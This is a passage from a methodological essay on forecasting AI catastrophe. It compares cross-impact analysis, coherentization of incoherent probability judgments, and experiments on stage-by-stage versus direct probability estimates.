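Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, accept that experts will contradict themselves and look for the distribution that fits their answers best. They ask for a cross-impact multiplier, which is how many times as likely event a becomes when b is known to happen:

$$C_{ab} = \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(a \text{ and } b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} = C_{ba}$$

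A multiplier of 1 means the events are independent. Because the multiplier is the same in both directions, experts make half as many judgments and cannot contradict themselves as in the plastics example. They can still give a multiplier that is too large. In the example with P(A) = 0.3, the expert's 0.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.33, but the multiplier cannot exceed 2 with those overall probabilities.

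Roponen and Salo illustrate the method with the electricity supply of an imaginary island, Soisalo, in 2060. The example has three uncertain factors: nuclear power production (three possible levels), renewable production (four) and energy storage capacity (three), which makes 36 scenarios. The multipliers look reasonable, but multiplying them by the overall probabilities gives twelve joint probabilities for nuclear power and renewables that add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

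The method builds a coherent distribution in steps:

1. It starts with the experts' probabilities for the first factor, here nuclear power.
2. It adds renewables, choosing the probability of each level of renewables given each level of nuclear power. These have to reproduce the experts' overall probabilities for renewables exactly, and otherwise come as close as possible to their multipliers.
3. It uses the chain rule to calculate the probability of each combination of nuclear power and renewables.
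4. It adds storage in the same way, given each of those combinations, and would continue until no factors were left.

"As close as possible" means that the method minimises the sum of squared differences between the fitted joint probabilities, q, and those the experts' answers imply:

$$\sum \big(q(a \text{ and } b) - C_{ab}\,P(a)\,P(b)\big)^2$$

The sum covers every multiplier that the experts gave for the new factor. With the single multiplier of 2.33, the implied joint probability is 0.35. The closest possible value is 0.3, so the repaired P(A|B) is 0.6, the same as under Enzer's rule. The repaired value is coherent, but it implies that A never happens without B, which the expert did not say.

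That result comes from keeping the overall probabilities fixed and adjusting only the multipliers. This choice is questionable because many users of cross-impact analysis assume that conditional probabilities may be easier to judge than overall ones. An expert who gives an overall probability has to average over everything else that might happen. Gordon says that conditional judgments have not been proved more accurate, but there is no obvious reason to trust them less.

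After the fit, Roponen and Salo compare each expert multiplier with the one that the fitted distribution implies, and flag the largest discrepancy so that the experts can reconsider that answer. They measure the discrepancy in either the multiplier or the joint probability, and these measures can give very different results for rare events. If two events each have a 1% chance, changing their multiplier from 50 to 20 changes their joint probability by only 0.3 percentage points. If both have a 50% chance, changing the multiplier from 1.3 to 1.1 changes it by 5 points. Because the fit uses squared differences in joint probability, it penalises the second change nearly 280 times as heavily. The fit could therefore badly distort a judgment about an unlikely catastrophe to make small improvements elsewhere.

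The order of the factors also matters, because judgments about later factors cannot change the probabilities already fitted for earlier ones. Roponen and Salo therefore recommend starting with factors that the others do not affect. They tested the method on ten random distributions with eight factors each. Different orders gave nearly the same results, and these were close to the results of fitting everything at once. But they had calculated the multipliers from actual distributions, so the inputs were coherent. The test does not show how much the order matters when experts contradict themselves and the method has to change some experts' answers but not others'.

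They also applied the method to the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces, with 11 factors and 177,147 scenarios. Experts could skip pairs of factors they thought were independent, and the calculation took under four seconds on a laptop. To save time, the experts answered on a scale from −3 to 3, which stood for multipliers from a third to 3. One row of their answers implied that stable growth in the industry would make at least one level of printing costs more likely and none less likely, which is impossible.

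That scale would be too narrow for AI catastrophe. One superforecaster in the conditional trees study thought a particular event would make extinction a hundred times as likely. The method itself allows a multiplier that large, but the experts would have to state it directly.

### What pairs of events leave out

Coherent judgments about every pair of stages still leave many joint distributions possible. Suppose three stages each have a 50% chance and every multiplier is 1, so learning whether one stage happens doesn't change the probability of any other. With these same probabilities and multipliers, the chance that all three happen is 12.5% if all three are independent, 0% if the third happens exactly when only one of the first two does, and 25% if the third happens exactly when the first two have the same outcome.

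A chain avoids this problem because forecasters estimate the probability of the third stage given both of the first two. They would answer 50% in the first case, 0% in the second and 100% in the third.

Roponen and Salo's test also showed this loss of information. The fitted distributions matched every overall probability and multiplier, but otherwise had nothing in common with the random distributions that had produced those values. When many distributions fit equally well, their program returns one that treats all scenarios nearly alike, which they consider appropriate when nobody has given information about the dependencies. They could also add judgments about particular groups of three or more events, but collecting judgments for every group would take far too long. A second calculation can find the highest or lowest probability a scenario can have given the fitted multipliers. That range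 would be more informative than a single number for a catastrophe that needs several things to go wrong together.

### Cross-impact balances

Some versions of the method avoid incoherent probabilities by not using probabilities. In cross-impact balances, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, experts score how strongly each outcome of one factor promotes or hinders each outcome of another, from −3 to 3. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible outcome of a factor receives from the scenario's outcomes for the other factors. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, its outcome has a total at least as high as any alternative.

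Suppose there are two factors, AI progress (fast or slow) and regulation (strict or lax). Fast progress promotes strict regulation and slow progress promotes lax regulation, while strict regulation promotes slow progress and lax regulation promotes fast progress. None of the four scenarios is consistent:

| Scenario | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Fast progress, strict regulation | Strict regulation favours slow progress |
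| Slow progress, strict regulation | Slow progress favours lax regulation |
| Slow progress, lax regulation | Lax regulation favours fast progress |
| Fast progress, lax regulation | Fast progress favours strict regulation |

Even so, one of these futures must happen. An analyst might reasonably conclude that the situation will keep changing, but the test does not show how likely each combination is at a given date.

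*Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem also occurs in larger examples. In one of Weimer-Jehle's examples, only three of the 324 scenarios passed the test. Salo and colleagues also constructed a three-factor example in which none of the 27 scenarios passed.

They think this makes the method unsafe for assessing serious risks. A safety assessment should not underestimate the danger, and the total risk is the sum of the risks from all scenarios:

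$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{harm} \mid s)$$

Leaving out a scenario in which harm is possible makes this sum too low. Salo and colleagues object that the method provides no principled way to check whether the analyst has included enough dangerous scenarios. They do not claim that it always understates risk, because the analyst can deliberately add such scenarios back. The lack of such a check matters for AI catastrophe, where the disagreement is largely about scenarios many people consider unlikely.

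Salo and colleagues prefer to keep every scenario and ask experts for ranges instead of exact numbers. Before each new answer, a computer calculates which values would be compatible with the earlier ones. This prevents contradictions, but if an early answer was wrong, a later and better one may fall outside the permitted range. The experts may also learn less because they have fewer contradictions to discover and resolve, which Gordon considers one of the main benefits of the exercise.

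A second calculation finds the highest risk that the answers allow. In an illustration based on a Belgian nuclear waste repository, with 1,152 scenarios, Salo and colleagues calculated the maximum probability that radiation would exceed a safety threshold. (The results do not describe the repository's actual safety.) The maximum was 57.6% when they used only the overall probabilities of the outcomes, and 57.1% when they added ranges for the multipliers between directly linked factors. It fell to 42.7% when they also assumed that six of the factors were almost independent of each other, so most of the reduction came from that assumption. Near-independence would be hard to defend for AI, where one cause, such as a careless race between companies, could make many things go wrong.

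### Uses in AI forecasting

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests that companies trying to build AGI could use cross-impact analysis before important decisions. A company considering whether to release a model could list events such as a rival's release, a new funding round or the founding of another AI company. Experts would estimate how each event would affect the others, and the company could then test how its own release would affect the full set of events. Koessler and Schuett recommend asking the experts for probabilities instead of scores from −3 to 3.

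However, they only "encourage" the use of cross-impact analysis, the weakest of their three levels of recommendation, because it is complicated and can take several months. They found theoretical arguments that it might be accurate but no empirical studies. They also warn that Monte Carlo simulations focus on the most likely scenarios and may miss catastrophes. In a thousand runs, a scenario with a 0.1% chance appears once on average, and more than a third of the time it does not appear at all.

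Koessler and Schuett cite one application to AI, by Kilian and colleagues in 2023, who used the method to explore how AI might develop around the world. They found four groups of scenarios:

- slow progress, with AI spreading widely among protectionist countries
- moderate progress, with power passing from governments to leading AI companies
- moderate progress, with many less capable systems spread across the economy
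- fast, centralised progress that begins in a non-Western country

Each group carries different risks. This could help people plan for several futures, but Koessler and Schuett do not report any probability of catastrophe from the study.

Language models could take over much of the tedious work. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash Preview play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts argued about 15 factors with three possible states each. This required 1,890 scores, and the experts recorded how confident they were in each one. The transcripts of this and later stages exceed 250,000 words, and a reader can look up the reasons for any score in them.

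Ross and Ross call their analysis probabilistic, but it uses cross-impact balances with random noise added to the scores, with more noise where the panel was less confident. How often a scenario appears in their simulations therefore depends partly on how much noise they add, and is not an estimate of its probability. They also use one model to simulate all five experts, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Ross and Ross largely follow Jackson and colleagues' recommendation to put simulated experts through the same kind of structured process as human ones, but this process cannot make the experts independent.

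A limited search found no published estimate of AI catastrophe that rests on a probabilistic cross-impact matrix. The conditional trees study collected part of one. It gathered estimates of how dozens of events would change the probability of extinction, but its main survey did not cover how those events would affect each other. The study's follow-up covered all 16 combinations of four events. This gives more information than a matrix of pairs and leaves less room for contradiction, but the number of combinations doubles with each added event. Ten events would have 1,024 combinations, while a matrix of symmetric multipliers would need only ten overall probabilities and 45 multipliers.

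## Adjusting judgments until they cohere

Some cross-impact programs replace contradictory answers with the closest consistent ones. Coherentization applies the same idea to any set of probability judgments. If someone's stage probabilities multiply to 5% but they directly estimate the same path at 1%, coherentization adjusts the numbers until they agree. A suitable repair is guaranteed to score better than the original judgments, though this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In this example, the repaired risk can be anywhere from about 2% to 5%, depending on how the researcher measures closeness.

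### The coherent approximation principle

Suppose someone gives Carlsmith's six-premise path a probability of 5%, but gives AI catastrophe by any route, including that path, only 3%. Measured by the sum of squared changes, the nearest coherent pair is 4% and 4%. Each number moves by one percentage point, so the sum is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002.

The psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi proposed this rule in 2006 as the coherent approximation principle. It selects the coherent list of judgments with the smallest sum of squared differences from what people said. Mathematicians call this a projection. Each list of judgments is a point in a space with one dimension per judgment, the coherent lists fill a region, and the rule moves the original point to the nearest point in the region.

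The rule also works for panels. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example in which three people each skip a question. Alice gives q a 20% chance, Bob gives "p and q" 40%, and Chris gives both of these 0%. Each person's answers are consistent, but the averages are 10% for q and 20% for "p and q", which cannot be more likely than q alone. The rule treats everyone's answers as one list and adjusts them together. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* recommends the approach partly because it lets experts choose which events to judge. That would suit AI risk, where a cybersecurity expert may have a view on premise 4 but none on premise 2.

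Large problems are hard to compute. With n yes-or-no events there are up to 2ⁿ scenarios to consider, and Predd and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that computer scientists know no method that is fast in every case. Their own method gives an approximate answer by working on small groups of judgments:

1. Sort the judgments into small groups, such as an event with its negation, or "p and q" with p and q.
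2. Replace the numbers in the first group with the nearest coherent ones.
3. Do the same for each of the other groups, using the updated numbers.
4. Go through all the groups again until the numbers stop changing.

On a set of 1,598 forecasts, this method took about 10 seconds, compared with several hours for Osherson and Vardi's program. But the whole set can still be incoherent even when every group is coherent, as when three events are judged mutually exclusive and each is given a 50% chance. A single chain of six premises has only 64 scenarios, so a computer can make its probabilities coherent without this shortcut.

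### Why a repaired forecast scores better

In the example of 5% and 3%, the repaired pair gets a lower total Brier score than the original pair whatever happens:

| What happens | Score of 5% and 3% | Score of 4% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by the six-premise path | 1.8434 | 1.8432 |
| Catastrophe by another route | 0.9434 | 0.9232 |
| No catastrophe | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |

Predd and colleagues prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible case. Coherent forecasts have no such alternative.

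The reason is geometric. The rows of the table correspond to the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where 1 marks an event that happens and 0 marks one that doesn't. Every coherent pair is a mixture of these three points, so the coherent pairs form a triangle with these corners. The Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that comes true. The original forecast lies outside the triangle, and the repair moves it to the nearest point on the triangle, which brings it closer to all three corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the score improves by at least the square of the distance moved, here 0.0002.

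The guarantee applies to the total score, not to each estimate. If no catastrophe happens, the estimate for catastrophe by any route scores worse after the repair, because it rose from 3% to 4%. The improvement in the other estimate more than makes up for this.

The guarantee also depends on measuring distance in a way that matches the scoring rule. With some measures, the distance from the coherent set to the original judgments differs from the distance in the other direction. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, points out that better accuracy is guaranteed only by minimising the distance from the coherent set to the original judgments.

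### Repairing conditional probabilities

A conditional forecast cannot be checked if its condition never happens. If nobody builds APS systems, we will not learn whether they would have sought power. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes the usual solution, which is to score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2011), in *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules*, prove that the theorem still holds with this change for all bounded, continuous, strictly proper rules. Their proof does not cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded, but the logarithmic repair of the three-judgment example did gain 0.020 in every case.

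Conditional probabilities do make the nearest coherent set harder to find. The rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 is linear, but this rule is not:

$$P(A \wedge B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

The rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) multiplies two unknowns, so the coherent sets form a curved surface instead of a region with flat sides. The average of two coherent sets can therefore be incoherent. If one forecaster gives P(A) = 0.9 and P(B|A) = 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, each implies a 0.09 probability that both events happen. Averaging all three numbers gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.09, but coherence would require the third to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For methods that rely on flat sides, such as repairing small groups of judgments in turn, the guarantees no longer hold. In large problems, a computer may also settle on a coherent set that is closer to the original judgments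 than its neighbours are, but not the closest overall.

The three-judgment example is small enough to work through. The stated values are 0.5 for P(A), 0.4 for P(B|A) and 0.1 for both events. Let p and q be the repaired values of the first two, so that the third is pq. The sum to minimise is:

$$(p-0.5)^2 + (q-0.4)^2 + (pq-0.1)^2$$

Setting its derivatives to zero gives:

$$p = 0.5 - q\,(pq-0.1), \qquad q = 0.4 - p\,(pq-0.1)$$

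Putting the original 0.5 and 0.4 into the right-hand sides gives 0.46 and 0.35. Putting those back in gives 0.479 and 0.372. After a few more rounds, the values settle at about 0.473 and 0.365, whose product is 0.173.

This repair does not guarantee a better score if the conditional forecast counts only when A happens. If A happens without B, the total Brier score worsens from 0.42 to 0.44. To restore the guarantee, the researcher has to multiply the squared change in P(B|A) by p, because that forecast counts only if A happens. The score then improves by 0.006 in every case.

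| Version | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judgments | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Squared changes, unweighted | 0.473 | 0.365 | 0.173 |
| Squared changes, with the conditional weighted by P(A) | 0.477 | 0.338 | 0.162 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.464 | 0.308 | 0.143 |

All three repairs put the probability of both events between the stated 0.1 and the implied 0.2, but they disagree about where.

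### How the choice of distance affects small risks

The disagreement grows when the final probability is small. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's six probabilities, which multiply to 5.1%, but directly estimates the probability of the same path at 1%.

| Method | Repaired probability of the path |
|---|---|
| Keep the six stage probabilities | 5.1% |
| Squared changes, unweighted | 4.9% |
| Squared changes, each stage weighted by the chance of reaching it | 4.4% |
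| Logarithmic score | 2.3% |
| Keep the direct estimate | 1% |

With unweighted squared changes, no stage probability moves by more than half a percentage point, but the direct estimate rises from 1% to 4.9%. This measure counts only percentage points, so a nearly fivefold increase in the direct estimate counts as a small change. The logarithmic repair is more sensitive to relative changes in small probabilities, so it stays closer to the direct estimate and lowers the stage probabilities instead. Premise 5, for example, falls from 40% to 23%.

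Making probabilities coherent can reduce a small one to zero. Suppose somebody divides the future of AI into four outcomes and gives them 60%, 40%, 18% and, for catastrophe, 2%, which add up to 120%. Minimising the sum of squared changes takes six points from each of the first three and cuts catastrophe to zero. Dividing every number by 1.2 also gives a coherent set, but leaves catastrophe at about 1.7%. Pettigrew shows that this rescaling gives the nearest coherent set by a logarithmic measure, the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence.

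A researcher who publishes a repaired estimate of catastrophe should also publish the original judgments and say which distance measure they used, so that readers can tell how much of the final figure came from the forecaster and how much from the repair.

### Whom to trust when the numbers conflict

Before adjusting any judgments, the researcher should check that the direct estimate covers only the path that the stages describe. If it also covers other paths, forcing it to match the product of the stage probabilities would be a mistake.

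If the judgments conflict, the researcher can give more weight to the ones they trust more. In the three-judgment example, counting changes to the two stages ten times as heavily as changes to the direct estimate gives 0.196 for both events, close to the 0.2 that the stages imply. Counting changes to the direct estimate ten times as heavily gives 0.125. Predd and colleagues point out that weighting all squared changes equally is the right choice if every stated number is a coherent belief plus random noise of the same typical size. This is a special case of a 1979 model by Lindley, Tversky and Brown. Noise of the same size is hard to believe for estimates of catastrophe, because an error of four percentage points is unremarkable in an estimate of 65% but would be enormous in an estimate of 1%.

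If the noise model discussed earlier is right, direct estimates of small risks are too high on average. In that example, the person's real belief was 5.1%, their stages multiplied to 4.3%, and their direct estimate averaged 14.1%. The logarithmic repair of those figures gives 7.9%, which is further from the real belief than the product of the stages. Unweighted squares give 4.7%, which is closer, but only because the direct estimate has almost no effect on the result. If the person had forgotten some routes to disaster within each stage, trusting the stages would be the wrong choice.

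Researchers can also return the conflict to the forecaster to resolve, as the staff of the conditional trees study did. The forecaster may know which number they gave carelessly, which no formula can detect. But they may also change whichever number is easiest to change, or replace the direct estimate with the product of the stages. The numbers would then be consistent, but the researcher would not know whether the stages or the direct estimate better reflected what the forecaster believed.

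If nobody can say which number is wrong, the researcher can report a range. For the person who estimated six stages and gave a direct estimate of 1%, the range would be 1% to 5.1%. This shows that the conflict is unresolved, which a repaired figure of 2.3% or 4.9% would hide. The range is not a confidence interval, since the true risk could easily lie outside it.

### Repairing before or after pooling

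When several forecasters give incoherent answers, a researcher could repair each person's answers and then average them, or average first and repair the result. In Pettigrew's example, two flu experts estimate the chance of a pandemic in a certain year. Amira gives a pandemic 50% and no pandemic 10%, while Benito gives them 20% and 60%. Repairing each expert's answers with the smallest total squared change gives 70% and 30% for Amira and 30% and 70% for Benito, so the average chance of a pandemic is 50%. Averaging first gives 35% for each possibility, and the same repair raises both to 50%.

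Rescaling doesn't have this property when the researcher uses ordinary averages. It turns Amira's chance of a pandemic into 83% and Benito's into 25%, which average to 54%, but rescaling the average of their original judgments gives 50%. With geometric averages, the order makes no difference. Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distances called the additive Bregman divergences, only squared changes make the order irrelevant for ordinary averages, and only the logarithmic measure behind rescaling does so for geometric averages.

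He argues that a researcher should want the order not to matter, because otherwise they would have to choose between two answers without a good reason. He considers the objection that the cause of the incoherence might favour one order, for instance if people had judged each possibility separately, but finds that example unconvincing.

The result for squared changes assumes that no probability reaches zero during the repair. In the example with four outcomes, one person's 2% for catastrophe became 0%. If a second person gives each outcome 25%, repairing first and then averaging puts catastrophe at 12.5%, but averaging first and then repairing puts it at 11%. This can easily happen when one outcome is a rare disaster.

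Conditional probabilities cause a bigger problem, because averaging them one by one can turn coherent forecasts into an incoherent set, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.1. For stage-wise estimates, the researcher should first make each person's answers coherent and then combine them with a linear pool.

### Evidence that repair improves accuracy

Predd and colleagues tested their method on five existing sets of forecasts. Each person judged 10 simple events and 24 that joined two events with "and" or "or". The table gives the average Brier score. The last column shows the score when the principle is used to combine everyone's answers.

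| Subject | People | Original | Each person repaired | Ordinary average | Combined and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

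Repairing each person's answers separately improved the scores by 9% to 19%. Averaging without any repair improved them more in four of the five sets, and doing both did best in all five. The theorem implies that repair will improve the Brier score, so these results add only the size of the gain. Better evidence is the difference between people's average probability for events that happened and for events that didn't, which the theorem doesn't guarantee will improve. Individual repair increased this difference in every set, for example from 6 to 11 percentage points for stocks.

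Even so, someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than the average forecaster did after repair on stocks or on Houston. None of the events was conditional, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on a chain of stages.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in each, and estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Half of them used a standard technique for comparing hypotheses, which did not help. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% without the technique and 177% with it.

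Mandel and colleagues compared the answers with the correct probabilities given by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe. The analysts were wrong by 23 percentage points on average. Repairing each analyst's answers cut this to 15 points, a 35% reduction. Averaging all 50 repaired sets cut it to 9 points, for a total reduction of 61%. Averaging therefore accounted for a little under half of the improvement.

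Much of this gain requires no insight from the analysts. Mandel and colleagues also generated random answers, and repairing those cut the average error from 33 points to 21, a 36% reduction. Averaging helped the random answers about as much as it helped the real ones. An analyst who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been wrong by 13.5 points, less than the average analyst's error after repair. However, averaging did bring out some real knowledge, because it improved the ranking of the four tribes when applied to the analysts' answers but not when applied to random ones.

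Adjusting the analysts' probabilities worked well here partly because they were too high in total, so lowering them was bound to help. When someone's stage probabilities imply 5% and their direct estimate is 1%, there is no similar way to tell whether to raise the 1% or lower the 5%.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Incoherence might also show whose opinions deserve less weight. In the method Mandel and colleagues tested, each person's weight is:

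$$w = e^{-5d}$$

Here d is the distance from the person's answers to the nearest coherent set, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Someone whose answers are already coherent has a weight of 1. Someone who gives each of the four tribes 50% has a distance of 0.5 and a weight of 0.08.

Mandel and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues in 2011 and Karvetski and colleagues in 2013 had found such weights better than equal ones. In the 2013 study, people judged whether answers to general knowledge questions were true. Repairing their judgments improved accuracy, and weighting improved it substantially further. But with the intelligence analysts, weighting did slightly worse than a plain average. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the more coherent people in the general knowledge study may have known more facts, whereas the analysts all had the same information in front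 of them.

Weighting might suit forecasts of AI catastrophe, because they depend on knowledge as well as reasoning, but the formula would give too much weight to the wrong people in the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report. The 13 who probably multiplied their stage estimates to get their overall answer would get full weight without any real test of their coherence. AI expert 10, who gave figures of 0.005% and 0.1%, would lose less than 1% of their weight because the figures are so close in percentage points.

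### Repairing forecasts by language models

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of repairing forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search for news published before each question. The forecasts covered 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 based on regularly updated data. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as its opposite, the alternative outcomes, or stricter and looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 answered each one separately and often contradicted itself.

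| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Project onto the nearest coherent set | −2.8% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% |
| Train a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading the reasons for them | −9.3% |
| The same, without the reasons | −2.7% |
| The same with the reasons, but without rewarding consistency | −9.7% |

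Giving GPT-5.1 its conflicting forecasts to reconcile made them consistent but less accurate. It could not see its earlier reasoning, though, so this is more like showing a person only their old numbers than reminding them why they gave them. The smaller model did best when it could read the reasons, and it removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. But it was no less accurate when trained without a reward for consistency, so its accuracy seems to have come from the reasons and the training rather than from the added consistency.

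Yuan and colleagues warn that naive projection can reduce accuracy. In their example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both estimates become more accurate. If they are 40% and 30%, the first estimate was exactly right and projection makes it 5 percentage points too high.

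The warning is compatible with the theorem. In the bad case the total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second number improves more than the first gets worse. But the Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions, not the related ones, so the theorem did not guarantee that projection would improve those scores. Similarly, the repair may improve the stages of an AI forecast while making the final probability of catastrophe worse, which is a problem for readers who care only about that probability.

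### How small the guaranteed gain can be

The guarantee can be worth very little, as AI expert 10's figures show. If 0.005% and 0.1% are treated as two answers to the same question, the repair that minimizes squared changes sets both to about 0.05%. This is guaranteed to improve the total Brier score, but by less than one part in two million. If the real risk was 5%, the repaired answers would still be about a hundred times too low, and that error would worsen the expected total score by more than ten thousand times as much as the repair improves it.

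Coherentization doesn't change sets of judgments that are already coherent. In the earlier example, it would leave unchanged both the sceptic's one in a million and the worrier's 94%, although at least one of them must be badly wrong.

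## Stage-by-stage and direct forecasts compared

Repairing contradictory judgments makes them consistent, but it does not show which was closer to the truth. Researchers need questions with known answers to learn whether stage-by-stage or direct estimates are more accurate. The few experiments that have used such questions have produced conflicting results, partly because they split the questions in different ways.

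### Experiments on probabilities

*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) reports the experiment closest to a multi-stage estimate. In it, 36 people forecast real events. They estimated the probabilities of some compound events directly, and also gave the marginal and conditional probabilities from which the researchers could calculate a second forecast of the same events.

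The calculated forecasts were no better than the direct ones in calibration or resolution. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Resolution is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. People also forecast compound events about as well as simple ones, which Wright and colleagues had not expected. They concluded that people may do as well by judging a complex event directly as by splitting it up.

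In this study, the people with the most coherent answers were not reliably the most accurate forecasters. The language models described earlier showed a much closer link between coherence and accuracy on some checks. The format of the answers mattered more: most people were more coherent when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds, and 29 of the 36 were better calibrated. This is awkward for research on extinction, where the probabilities are often so small that odds seem the natural way to express them.

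The study had only 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between the methods. It is evidence against a large advantage for multiplying stage probabilities, at least among untrained forecasters like its participants.

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, did find an advantage for splitting questions up. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Some estimates were direct. For the others, the students supposed each possible outcome of a related event in turn and gave a probability under each. For example, someone unsure whether one city is larger than another might first suppose that the first city is the country's capital, and then suppose that it isn't. A formula then combined the answers.

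The students filled in the questionnaire more than once, and the combined estimates changed less between sittings than the direct ones. The combined estimates were also more accurate under a quadratic scoring rule (the Brier score is one example). Kleinmuntz and colleagues say this is because some of the random errors cancelled out and the combined estimates were less likely to be too extreme.

Neither benefit necessarily applies to Carlsmith's method. The students' conditional answers covered every case, so the formula took a weighted average of them, which moderates extreme answers because it always lies between the lowest and the highest. Carlsmith's method multiplies the probabilities along a single path, so the result is never higher than the lowest of them and tends to be small.

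### How random errors combine

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived the random error in a combined estimate from the errors in its parts, and compared it with the error in a direct estimate. They used a model from psychological measurement, in which a person's answer varies randomly around a stable underlying value.

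Suppose that every probability a person states has a typical random error of 10 percentage points, and that the errors are independent. The person thinks B has a 50% chance of happening, and that A has a 70% chance if B happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The weighted average for A is then 50%, with a typical error of 8.2 points. This is smaller than the 10-point error of a direct estimate because each conditional probability has a weight of only one half, and their errors often offset each other.

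The gain disappears if A depends heavily on B. With conditional probabilities of 90% and 10%, the typical error of the average is 10.8 points, because a mistake about B's probability changes the average a lot.

Multiplication works differently. If *r* is the typical error of a product as a share of its true value, and r₁ to rₙ are the same for the stages, then for independent errors that are zero on average:

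$$1 + r^2 = (1 + r_1^2)(1 + r_2^2)\cdots(1 + r_n^2)$$

If two stages each have a true probability of 50%, and each estimate is typically off by 10 points, each has a relative error of 20%. The product of the two estimates is typically off by 7 points from the true value of 25%. The absolute error is smaller than for either stage, but the relative error has grown to 29%.

If Carlsmith's six probabilities were correct on average but each varied by 10 points, their product of 5.1% would typically be wrong by about 2.4 points. Multiplying would then have less random error than a direct estimate of the same path only if the direct estimate varied by more than 2.4 points. Researchers could measure this variation by asking the same people twice, some weeks apart, as Kleinmuntz and colleagues did.

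Errors in the same direction are much more harmful. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Lowering all six of Carlsmith's probabilities by a fifth would reduce his 5.1% estimate to 1.3%. A forecaster who is generally too optimistic or too gloomy about AI will make such errors, and asking the same person again won't reveal them.

### Guessing large numbers

The two-factor example comes from *Judgmental Decomposition*, in which MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested multiplication on quantities. They randomly assigned 280 people either to guess a number directly or to estimate several factors that multiply to it. For six of the ten problems, the table shows how many times too high or too low the typical answer was, so a perfect answer would score 1.

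| Quantity | True value | Direct guess | Product of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

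Multiplying gave better answers for five of the six numbers with at least seven digits, often by a huge margin, but worse answers for three of the four smaller numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalysed two older studies. Splitting the problem up helped with all nine of the very large and uncertain numbers but made no overall difference to the other six.

They think multiplication works when the factors are easier to estimate than the whole and people's errors in estimating them are not strongly correlated. The wheat problem met these conditions. In the problem about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each factor as much as about the final number, and their errors were not independent.

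People who estimated the factors were also slightly less overconfident, though still badly so. They expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the true value, but only 9% were. For direct guesses, the figures were 39% and 11%.

MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to misjudge very small numbers as well, by overestimating them. They gave the example of the chance of dying from botulism in a given year, about 1 in 100 million in the US, but did not test any such numbers. If they are right and the true risk of AI catastrophe is tiny, splitting up the question would help. If the risk is 20%, it is not extreme, and their results give no reason to prefer a stage-by-stage estimate. Their advice is therefore hard to follow here, because people disagree about whether the risk is extreme.

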